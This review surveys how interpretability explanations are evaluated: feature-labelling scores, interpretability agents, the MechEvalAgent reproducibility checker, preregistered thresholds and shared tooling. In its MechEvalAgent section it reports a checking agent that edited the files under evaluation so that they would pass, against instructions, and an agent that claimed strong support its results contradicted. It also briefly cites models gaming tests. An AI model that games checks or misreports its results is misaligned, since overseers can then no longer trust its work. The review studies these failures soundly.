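*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the procedure. GPT-4 reads the 20 texts, out of 50,000, that most activate a neuron, and writes a short label for the neuron. Another copy of GPT-4 then sees only the label and a text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

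Suppose a neuron responds to pets and the test text has five tokens:

| | My | dog | chased | her | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Predicted from "pets" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Predicted from "dogs" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If *a* is the real activation, *p* the predicted one, and *ā* and *p̄* their averages, the correlation is

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² · Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²)

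For "pets", the averages are 3 and 4, and *r* = 80/√(56 × 120), or about 0.98. For "dogs", *r* = 50/√(56 × 80), or about 0.75, because the label doesn't cover the cat. The label "animals" would also score 0.98, since every animal in the text is a pet.

Most of GPT-4's labels scored poorly, partly because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Only about one neuron in 300 had a label that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI admitted in a summary with the same title that most of those neurons were not very interesting. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) later found that labels for SAE features scored significantly higher than labels for neurons.

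Even a perfect correlation shows only that a label describes *when* a neuron is active. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. Bills and colleagues had a stricter test, in which they replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured the change in the model's output:

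score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation)

A label scores 1 if the output stays the same and 0 if its predictions work no better than the average. This test took a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used the correlation instead.

### Cheaper tests

An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so Paulo and colleagues argue that a good label should mainly distinguish texts that activate the feature from texts that do not. In their *detection* test, a language model is given the label and five excerpts at a time, and predicts which excerpts activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, the model judges whether marked words in an excerpt fit the label. Heap and colleagues used this kind of test on random networks.

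Testing 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) as the judge costs an estimated $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, compared with $3,600 to $18,700 for predicting every activation. The cheaper tests agreed with human ratings about as well as the expensive one did, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.59 for detection and 0.60 for predicting every activation.

The median label scored 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, while labels assigned to features at random scored 0.51 on both. But random networks and partly random SAEs can also score well on such tests, so a high score does not show that the model has learned anything.

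The two tests can also give conflicting results. One feature's label, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing. When the word "is" has been marked in a sentence, it obviously fits the label, but without the mark the label is little help, because so many sentences contain such a verb. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test.

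### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

A label based on a feature's strongest examples can miss what the weaker ones show. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that was active on "buffer", but also on "buff" and on "Buffy", a television character. The language model wrote a label from the strongest examples, and it covered only buffers that separate or protect things. That label scored 0.74 on detection, the same as the median label, so the score would not have looked suspicious. A label based on examples of all strengths included the other words and scored 0.93.

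*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports the same problem. A language model used the labels to pick out activating texts and words. On average, 85% of its choices were right, but it found only 64% of those it should have found.

Using examples of all strengths can make a label vague. For a feature about food and leftovers, it led to a label about prepositions, articles and words of possession, which scored only 0.54 on detection. The label based on the strongest examples scored 0.89.

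Detection caught that label because the label was nearly useless. A label that is correct but somewhat too broad is harder to catch. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a hypothetical neuron that responds to pets.

| Label | Share of activating pictures that fit the label | Share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron | Overlap |
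|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one. Of these measures, only the overlap gives a perfect score to "pet" alone. A common way to check a label is to show people the pictures that most activate the neuron and ask whether the label fits. This amounts to using the first measure, so it cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal".

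Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring methods by corrupting correct labels. They randomly removed half of the inputs that fitted a label, or added enough wrong ones to double the number, and checked whether the score fell. Only five methods reliably detected both changes, including overlap, the F1 score and ordinary correlation. Correlation failed when half of the test inputs came from the neuron's strongest examples, a shortcut that Bills and colleagues had used.

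Balanced accuracy, which gives active and inactive inputs equal weight, also failed because it often didn't fall when a label became too broad. Detection, as Paulo and colleagues use it, in effect measures balanced accuracy, because half of the test texts activate the feature.

A rare feature shows why this is a problem. Suppose a feature is active on one text in 1,000, and its label fits all of those texts plus an equal number of inactive ones. In a test with 100 activating texts and 100 random inactive texts, the label would fit all the activating texts and, on average, 0.1 of the inactive ones, so its expected accuracy would be 99.95%. But if someone used the label to search ordinary text for the feature, half of the results would be wrong.

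A better test includes inactive texts that resemble the active ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 50 texts that activate a similar feature but not the one under test. In the same paper, two language models from different developers write labels and test each other's, so neither grades its own. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that should not, then revises its label if the results contradict it. The survey of the field in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) also includes checking whether the same label fits unrelated features.

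### Good labels for unreliable features

A label can also look fine because the test doesn't measure how often the feature fails to respond to relevant text. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model texts that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and measured how many of those also activated the feature. They used no labels, so a bad label could not have caused a failure.

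Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. People who compared the failed texts with the feature's real examples, without knowing which were which, called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable. They said the same of 83% of further real examples, so the new texts were not the problem. Wider SAEs, which have more features, did worse on average.

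Only 82 of the 1,347 features (6%) failed. But the study left out about four-fifths of the original sample because those features were rare or were inactive on shortened versions of their own examples. The researchers give the example of a feature for harmful requests. If it responds to only some harmful requests, someone who relies on its label to monitor a model will miss the others.

Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. They tested labels for features' effects by amplifying each feature and checking whether its label became easier to guess from the model's output. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so a poor score on the usual tests may only mean that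 the label describes what activates the feature when it should describe what the feature does. *From Input to Output* presents an agent that describes both.

A language model can also label features without any example texts. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a feature's direction to a language model's activations and trains the model's later layers to describe the feature. This saves the compute needed to search for examples, and it works on features that were not in the training data. The labels still need the same tests as any others.

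### Agents that design their own experiments

To test a hypothesis about a neuron, a researcher makes new inputs as well as reading existing examples. MAIA, an early agent that Atkinson and Feucht describe, did this for image models. It could generate a picture, edit it and measure how a neuron's activation changed. On artificial neurons whose behavior was already known, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of an older one-step method, and slightly preferred them to descriptions written by people.

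In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach on circuits. They took six published analyses, which covered 143 attention heads and MLPs in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Two of the analyses looked at how GPT-2 small and a small Pythia model handle sentences like the one about Mary and John. In the other four, the models had to choose a later year, complete an acronym, recall an object's colour or keep track of which object was in which box.

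The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components in a circuit and had to explain what each one did. It could use the logit lens, look at attention patterns and patch activations. In each round it studied the latest results, proposed several hypotheses and designed experiments to choose between them. Claude then grouped the components by function. Finally, GPT-5 tried to match each explanation to one of the descriptions in the original paper.

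The agent tested one of GPT-2's name mover heads on sentences with other verbs, with three people, and with a company and a client instead of people. It concluded that the head copies the name of the person who isn't acting and works only for human names. It also said that this specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", but none of its experiments could have shown that.

The agent analysed each component three times. It made 6,382 tool calls in all, an average of 14.2 per analysis. The researchers compared it with a one-pass system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results from the same tools and wrote its explanation without running any experiments. Both systems came fairly close to the published answers, but the agent had no consistent advantage.

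### Problems with grading against published papers

The published answers were sometimes questionable. An earlier paper had called one head in the Pythia circuit a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. That doesn't prove the original description wrong, since it concerned one task and the new check covered text in general. But an agent that reported the inconsistency would have lost marks for disagreeing with the published answer.

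The problem is clearer in the circuit for tracking objects in boxes. The original paper describes 40 of its heads as fetching the right object. When Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples, 28 attended most to the right object in fewer than half of the examples, and one did in only 2%.

Grading only the final answer also ignores how a system reached it. The agent tested its ideas on new sentences and the one-pass system did not, but the two scored similarly. Haklay and colleagues consider the agent's experiments an important advantage that their scores could not measure. They may be right, but if the experiments do not lead to better explanations on some task, someone has to show that they are useful in another way, for example by catching mistakes on sentences the original researchers never tried.

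The most serious problem is that Claude had already memorized one of the answers. When the researchers asked it about GPT-2's circuit for the Mary and John task without giving it any data, it listed the heads by number and put 16 of the 18 in the right groups. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the paper.

This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, seldom used the paper's terms, and still made mistakes. For the task with objects in boxes, it said it did not know the circuit, but could guess a mechanism much like the published one. Such guesses are easier because few circuits are well known.

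To find out how much Claude relied on memory in the Mary and John task, the researchers corrupted its experimental results:

corrupted result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Both systems did much worse when α rose above 0.7, so they were not simply reciting the paper. At lower values, their scores hardly changed. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory, or it may still have detected the pattern despite the noise, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two.

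### Swapping components that supposedly do the same job

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping them should hardly affect the model. Each head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to and another that determines what information it passes on. They swap each set separately between two heads and measure how much the model's next-token predictions change. The average of the two changes is the "distance" between the heads.

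They then grade a system's groups with the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well separated groups are. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. Its score is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.4, *s* is 0.75. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table shows the average scores for five of the circuits.

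| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-pass system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups always scored higher than random ones, which suggests the score measures something real. Groups with higher scores also tended to match the published groups more closely, except in Pythia. But even the published groups scored only 0.02 for coloured objects, and nobody knows whether the problem lies in the groups or the test.

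The test grades the groups, not the explanations. An agent that correctly put the three name movers together but described them as "heads that detect punctuation" would get the same score as one that described them correctly. The test doesn't reveal memorisation, since a system that recited the published groups would earn the published score. It also can't show whether an agent ran sensible experiments.

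Swapping heads can also give misleading distances between them. Two heads may look interchangeable because neither matters much, or because backup heads compensate for the swap. Heads that do the same job in different layers may look different because each has adapted to the signals it normally receives. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept that leaves some of the problems unsolved.

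### Agents on circuits with known answers

Networks built around a known program offer another way to avoid relying on published explanations. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* uses 84 of the small networks in InterpBench, with 163 components whose roles follow from the programs. It leaves out the Mary and John task because models might have memorized it.

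Their agent, HyVE, also works on one component at a time. It observes the component, proposes a role and writes code for an intervention that could refute the proposal. If the test fails, it tries again, up to three times. At the end it assigns each component to one of five categories, describes what the component does, and works out the whole network's task. Two language models graded the descriptions, and the researchers kept the lower mark. These marks agreed well with those of human judges on a sample.

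| Model running the agent | Right category | Score for descriptions | Right task | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder (30 billion parameters) | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The results for categories are less impressive than they look, because always choosing the most common category would be right 44% of the time. The stronger models nearly always based their first hypotheses on what they had observed, but they had more trouble testing those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run.

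Experiments clearly helped here, unlike in the study by Haklay and colleagues. When the researchers removed the tests and kept the agent's first hypothesis, the share of tasks it identified fell by 14 percentage points with Gemini, 10 with Claude, 3 with GPT-5.4 and 1 with Qwen. The two studies' results may differ because Claude could remember or guess many of the published answers, which left less for experiments to add. The comparisons also differ, since HyVE could still write code to observe a component when it could not test its hypothesis.

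Even with a reliable answer key, grading only the outcome does not show how an agent reached its answer. The researchers also gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the task as often as HyVE did with the same model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. It only observed the network in 12, and in the other four it guessed the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

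The researchers then tested HyVE on a circuit of ten components that Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) uses to add three numbers. They worked out the reference answers themselves with targeted interventions. Human judges rated eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and only one of Gemini's. Gemini had produced the best descriptions for the small networks, but its descriptions of Llama often claimed that a component helped to cause the answer because the component's output pointed towards that answer in the logit lens. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but human researchers often make the same mistake, and the tests on small networks had revealed little of it.

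## Replication, tests fixed in advance and shared software

An AI agent repeated the study of sentences like the one about Mary and John and wrote that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis. Someone who read only that conclusion would have had no reason to doubt it, but the circuit the agent had found kept −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, which means the circuit slightly preferred the wrong one.

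In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) caught this mistake with MechEvalAgent, a group of AI agents that check interpretability research by running its code as well as reading the report.

### Rerunning thirty projects

The researchers tried MechEvalAgent on 30 projects. Ten were attempts by an AI agent to repeat published studies. Ten were the agent's work on open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The other ten were code that human researchers had released with their papers. MechEvalAgent judged every project against a pass-or-fail checklist covering three areas.

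*Coherence* covers whether the conclusions match the results, whether the code follows the plan, and whether the project justifies its choices and reports its uncertainty.

*Reproducibility* covers whether the code runs correctly and whether someone else can get the same results. A fresh agent repeats the work using the plan and code without seeing the original report, so it can't copy the conclusions. Another agent compares the two sets of results and allows differences of up to 5%.

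*Generality* tests whether the finding holds for a new model or new inputs. This test is easy to pass because the agent gets up to three attempts to find a suitable case and needs only one success.

More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure. The first figure makes the projects look worse than they were, because a project could fail if one block of code raised an error or repeated another block, and the agents that wrote the projects often fixed such errors in the next block. MechEvalAgent also checked each project three times, and a failure in any run counted. On average, projects passed 75% to 79% of the items, and human-written code did slightly better than the agents' work.

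Some of the failures were serious. In a project about how a model completes acronyms, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but the rerun gave 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples and hadn't said so, so readers couldn't have known what its figure measured. In another project, knocking out the supposed circuit did less damage than knocking out random components (0.73 times as much). Among the human projects, one lacked the code for two sets of published results, and another included a notebook that would not open. None of the 20 agent-written projects reported uncertainty adequately, while six of the ten human ones did.

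### How far to trust the checker

Human experts applied the same checklists and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. One that it missed was in a project on multilingual instructions, which reported an effect of +0.13 as if it applied to the whole task, although it came from translation alone. In another project, an expert criticised an unexplained switch to a different model. MechEvalAgent read the code and found that the switch happened only when the first model failed to load.

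The experts needed an average of 2.2 hours per project, and more than three hours for the human-written code. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour for the agents' projects and about an hour for the human-written ones.

MechEvalAgent's verdicts agreed with the experts' more than 80% of the time. Agreement fell to about 45% on average for versions that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. Running the code clearly helps, but this comparison overstates the benefit because many items ask whether the code runs or whether a replication succeeds. A checker that can't run anything has to guess at these, and the restricted versions tended to answer "fail". Chance could also account for much of the 80% agreement. MechEvalAgent passed about 76% of the items, and if the experts passed a similar share, they would have agreed about 64% of the time by chance.

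The bigger weakness is the human review. All three experts co-wrote the paper, so they were rating their own tool when they scored MechEvalAgent's reasoning above 4.7 out of 5. Only one expert reviewed each project, so nobody knows how often two would have agreed. Some of the 51 extra failures may also depend on how failure is defined. For example, MechEvalAgent and the experts agreed only 30–40% of the time on whether code was redundant.

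The checking agent's own work also needs checking. In early runs, it sometimes edited the files it was supposed to evaluate so that they would pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and began tracking changes. They also found that it tended to avoid negative feedback when an item was ambiguous. They recommend using such agents for the laborious checks that reviewers skip, and leaving questions of interpretation and importance to people. This seems right, as long as nobody treats a pass as evidence that an explanation is true. All 45,000 explanations of the XOR network would pass a test that only checked whether the code ran and reproduced the same numbers.

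### Thresholds chosen before the analysis

The agent that claimed strong support for its circuit never had to state how much of the model's preference the circuit must keep. Researchers in medicine and psychology often avoid this problem by preregistering a study, which means publishing the hypothesis, measurements and planned analysis before seeing the data.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, studied a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters that reads a string of brackets of three types. At each position, it outputs the type of the current bracket, the number of brackets still open, and whether the string has been valid so far. McCann set four numerical thresholds for an explanation of this network, then applied the same thresholds to four more networks trained from different random starting points.

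| Measure | Threshold | First network | Four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in outputs (Kullback–Leibler divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.00017 | 0.00002–0.00019 |
| Largest difference in weights (mean squared error, after alignment) | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26–0.30 |
| Correlation between predicted and measured effects of patching | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52–0.69 |
| Correlation between predicted and measured effects of ablation | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52–0.69 |

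The first network's three passes provide no evidence for the explanation, as McCann openly says. The plan had been to write the bracket algorithm as a program and compile it with Tracr, but Tracr was not available. McCann instead labelled the role of each part of the trained network and used that network as the explanation, so the two sets of weights were bound to match. The network was also bound to pass the two correlation tests, because the predictions came from integrated gradients, which gives the effect of an ablation exactly, apart from small numerical errors.

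The remaining test compared the network's outputs with the correct answers. The network missed the threshold by a factor of 1.74. Most of the error came from counting open brackets, where the network spread its probability between neighbouring numbers. Without a fixed threshold, it would have been easy to call the match nearly perfect.

For the other networks, the comparison was with the first network, and here every test could fail. Three of the four passed the test of outputs. All four failed the other tests by a wide margin, so an account of which parts matter in one network did not carry over to another that behaves almost identically. (The two correlations are the same measurement in this case, so they count as one failure.)

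### What the failures revealed

McCann originally planned to predict the effects of patching with attribution patching, a popular method that quickly estimates them from gradients. In three of the five bracket networks, its predictions were *negatively* correlated with the measured effects, and the best correlation was only 0.59. This is probably because gradients become small and noisy when a network has nearly finished training. Gupta and colleagues had suspected a similar problem in InterpBench. McCann found the problem again in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with about 70 million parameters, where the correlation was 0.05 for attribution patching and 0.98 for integrated gradients. That test covered only six layers and eight short texts, and gradient estimates are least reliable for changes as drastic as removing a whole layer, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about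 attribution patching.

The failures between networks led McCann to the paper's main claim, that separately trained networks do the same computation in coordinates that differ by a rotation. An SAE trained on one network did worse on another than predicting the average activation. After McCann rotated the second network's activations to match the first's, the SAE explained 98–99% of the variance in the bracket networks and 85–99% in nine versions of Pythia-70m.

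In the bracket networks, the SAE also explained 94–98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that two networks share features. A better measure is whether the same feature is active on the same text in both. On this measure, the average correlation in the Pythia models rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after the rotation, which suggests that the rotation explains part of the difference but far from all of it.

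Nearly all SAE directions from one Pythia model had a close match in another before any rotation, at least in the middle layers. That should not happen if a random rotation separates the two models. The SAEs may have started from the same random directions and hardly moved, as Korznikov and colleagues observed during ordinary training.

The study also shows how hard it is to stick to a plan. McCann describes a change in the training method as the only deviation, but the paper reports three others: the new method of prediction, the replacement of the compiled program, and a test with 10 million samples instead of 100 million. All four are in the paper, so readers can judge them. McCann also calls the thresholds "pre-registered", but the paper does not point to a dated public record of them. Posting the plan publicly before the analysis would have taken almost no effort and settled whether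 the thresholds were fixed in advance.

### Different rules for exploration

A fixed threshold suits a claim that is ready to be tested. At the start of a project, researchers often don't know what to measure, so any threshold they chose would be arbitrary. If they had to follow their first plan to the end, they would also miss things they hadn't expected. McCann set no threshold for how well a rotation should work because nobody was looking for a rotation.

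A result found with this freedom needs a new test, because an explanation will usually fit the data that suggested it. McCann lists five predictions for larger models but marks three as already confirmed by experiments in the same paper. The prediction that the rotation will also work in models with more than 10 billion parameters offers a better test, because McCann has not tried it. Anyone who runs that test should preregister it.

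Exploratory work can still be open to inspection. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved method for reading the concepts in a model's middle layers. Anthropic's interpretability team asks readers to treat such updates like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting. But Ayonrinde and Lindsey also released their code, the trained lenses and an interactive demonstration, so anyone can try the method on other examples. Modest claims and full access to the materials are a good standard for exploratory work. Listing the analyses that did not work would be even better, since one striking result is weaker evidence if the researchers tried fifty things to get it.

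### Software for reading and changing activations

Shared libraries reduce the risk that two teams will disagree only because one of them made a programming error. They also save a great deal of work, since researchers don't have to write their own code for every experiment.

TransformerLens lets a researcher record any activation in a language model, or replace it while the model runs. Older versions rebuilt each type of model inside the library, which was slow and could introduce differences from the original. The new version uses the original model from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and adds access points to it (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). It supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models when it came out in April 2026, and TransformerLens now lists more than 50 architecture families. It has no stated maximum model size, but at release the new version could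 not yet split a model across several processors, which in practice limited it to fairly small models.

The update also shows why a paper should state which version of a library it used. The old loading function adjusted a model's weights by default to make them easier to analyse, while the new one does not. Someone who moves an old experiment to the new function will get different activations unless they turn on a compatibility mode.

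nnsight does a similar job for any model written in PyTorch, the most common programming framework for neural networks. In a few lines of Python, a researcher can give GPT-2 the words "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", set the first layer's output to zero, and read the model's new prediction. The same code can run on the researcher's laptop or, with one changed setting, on a remote copy of a much larger model.

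The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) provides those remote copies. Northeastern University runs it with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models with up to 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3.1. NDIF's *Get Started* adds that access is free and that DeepSeek-R1 models are available. According to *The Fabric*, users need a US affiliation or collaborator, and people who don't program can run experiments in a web browser.

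Model size matters because some behaviour appears only in large models. *vLLM-Lens* (2026), which introduces another tool for working with activations, cites a study in which two very large models gamed or recognised tests, while smaller models did not. The tool's developers timed three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations, using machines with four H100 processors each.

| Model | Parameters | Machines | Time |
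|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 1 | 1 min 58 s |
| gpt-oss | 120 billion | 1 | 1 min 56 s |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 4 | 3 min 22 s |
| GLM-5 | 745 billion | 5 | 5 min 43 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 4 | 4 min 26 s |

The test of Kimi K2.5 took only about 1.2 hours of processor time, but few university groups have 16 such processors to run it on. The tool currently works only with the residual stream, so a researcher who wants to patch a single attention head needs to extend it or use another tool.

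### Shared features and circuits

Training SAEs for every layer of a model is expensive, so it helps when a company trains them once and releases them. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, which covers every size of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, far more than most outside groups could handle. Shared SAEs make results easier to compare because two teams can discuss exactly the same feature, but any faults in the SAEs then affect both teams' work.

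Neuronpedia is a website where people can look up such features, read their labels and see the texts that activate them. It hosts SAEs for models including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3 (32 billion parameters). According to Neuronpedia, the largest model it supported in November 2025 was Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters. Researchers can therefore record activations from much larger models than those with ready-made features.

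The site also runs circuit tracing, using a library that Anthropic released for open models. A user enters a prompt and gets a graph of how features influence each other and the output. Other people can open, annotate and test the graph. Neuronpedia reports that the library can now use nnsight to work with any model in Hugging Face's main library, though someone must first supply the sparse features for that model. Ordinary graphs don't show why a feature draws information from one position in the text and not another, but Neuronpedia offers graphs that do for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

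### One experiment from hypothesis to rerun

In Pando, Zhong and colleagues used several of these resources to test whether SAE features help an agent predict a model's decisions when the model gives no reasons.

They chose Gemma-2 partly because it is quick to train and already had SAEs and a circuit tracer. To plant a rule, they trained a small set of added weights on 100,000 examples. The examples used about 1,000 wordings so that the model would learn the rule and not a pattern in the text. They kept a model only if it got more than 95% of new cases right, and tested it with a wording it had never seen.

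For each example the agent saw, the researchers used gradients to find the SAE features that most influenced the answer. GPT-5.1 received the examples, these features and their labels, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to new inputs. The predictions were no better than those made from the examples alone.

Readers can check this because the online version of the paper links each number in the text to a command that reproduces it. The researchers also released the trained models, so nobody has to repeat the training. In the acronym project, a link like this would have led readers to the code that used only 20 examples.

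Running the same command again repeats any mistake in the code, so it can't replace a replication by someone who writes new code or uses a new model. This experiment also depends on two commercial models, and if OpenAI changes or withdraws them, the command may give a different answer or none at all. Saving the models' responses along with the code would at least let people check the later steps.

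Rerunning experiments can take little computing power. McCann lists the commands for the bracket and Pythia experiments, with the time each part took on one RTX 2060, a consumer gaming graphics card. Comparing the two gradient methods on Pythia-70m took 34.6 seconds, and all the experiments together took about 19 hours.

### Access to closed models

All these tools need a model's weights, or a host that has them. Companies keep the weights of many leading models secret. As NDIF points out, the commercial services for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users send inputs and receive outputs, but not see or change the computation in between. An outside researcher who doubts that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme on "rabbit" can give it the same couplet, but can't examine the activation that suggested the plan.

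This leaves a gap between the models that outsiders study and the ones most people use. *NDIF*, an overview of the project's tools, reports a survey of 184 interpretability studies. The survey found a 40% difference on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, between the models commonly analysed and frontier systems. Larger open models can narrow this gap, but they don't replace testing a finding on Claude itself.

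Outsiders might not need the weights to run such a test. In a 2023 paper, Bucknall and Trager proposed "structured access", in which a developer lets outside researchers run certain experiments on a model through a controlled interface. NDIF describes a technical design that could support this, and already works in this general way with open models. The researcher's code first runs on a simulation that has the model's structure but none of its data, which produces a list of the values to read or change at each step. The host then carries out those instructions while running the real model and returns only the results.

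A developer that offered this for a closed model would have to decide which requests to allow, because a large enough collection of activations might help someone copy the model. It would also have to keep old versions of the model available. Otherwise, if a result from one version of Claude did not appear in the next, outsiders could not tell whether the original finding was wrong or the model had changed.
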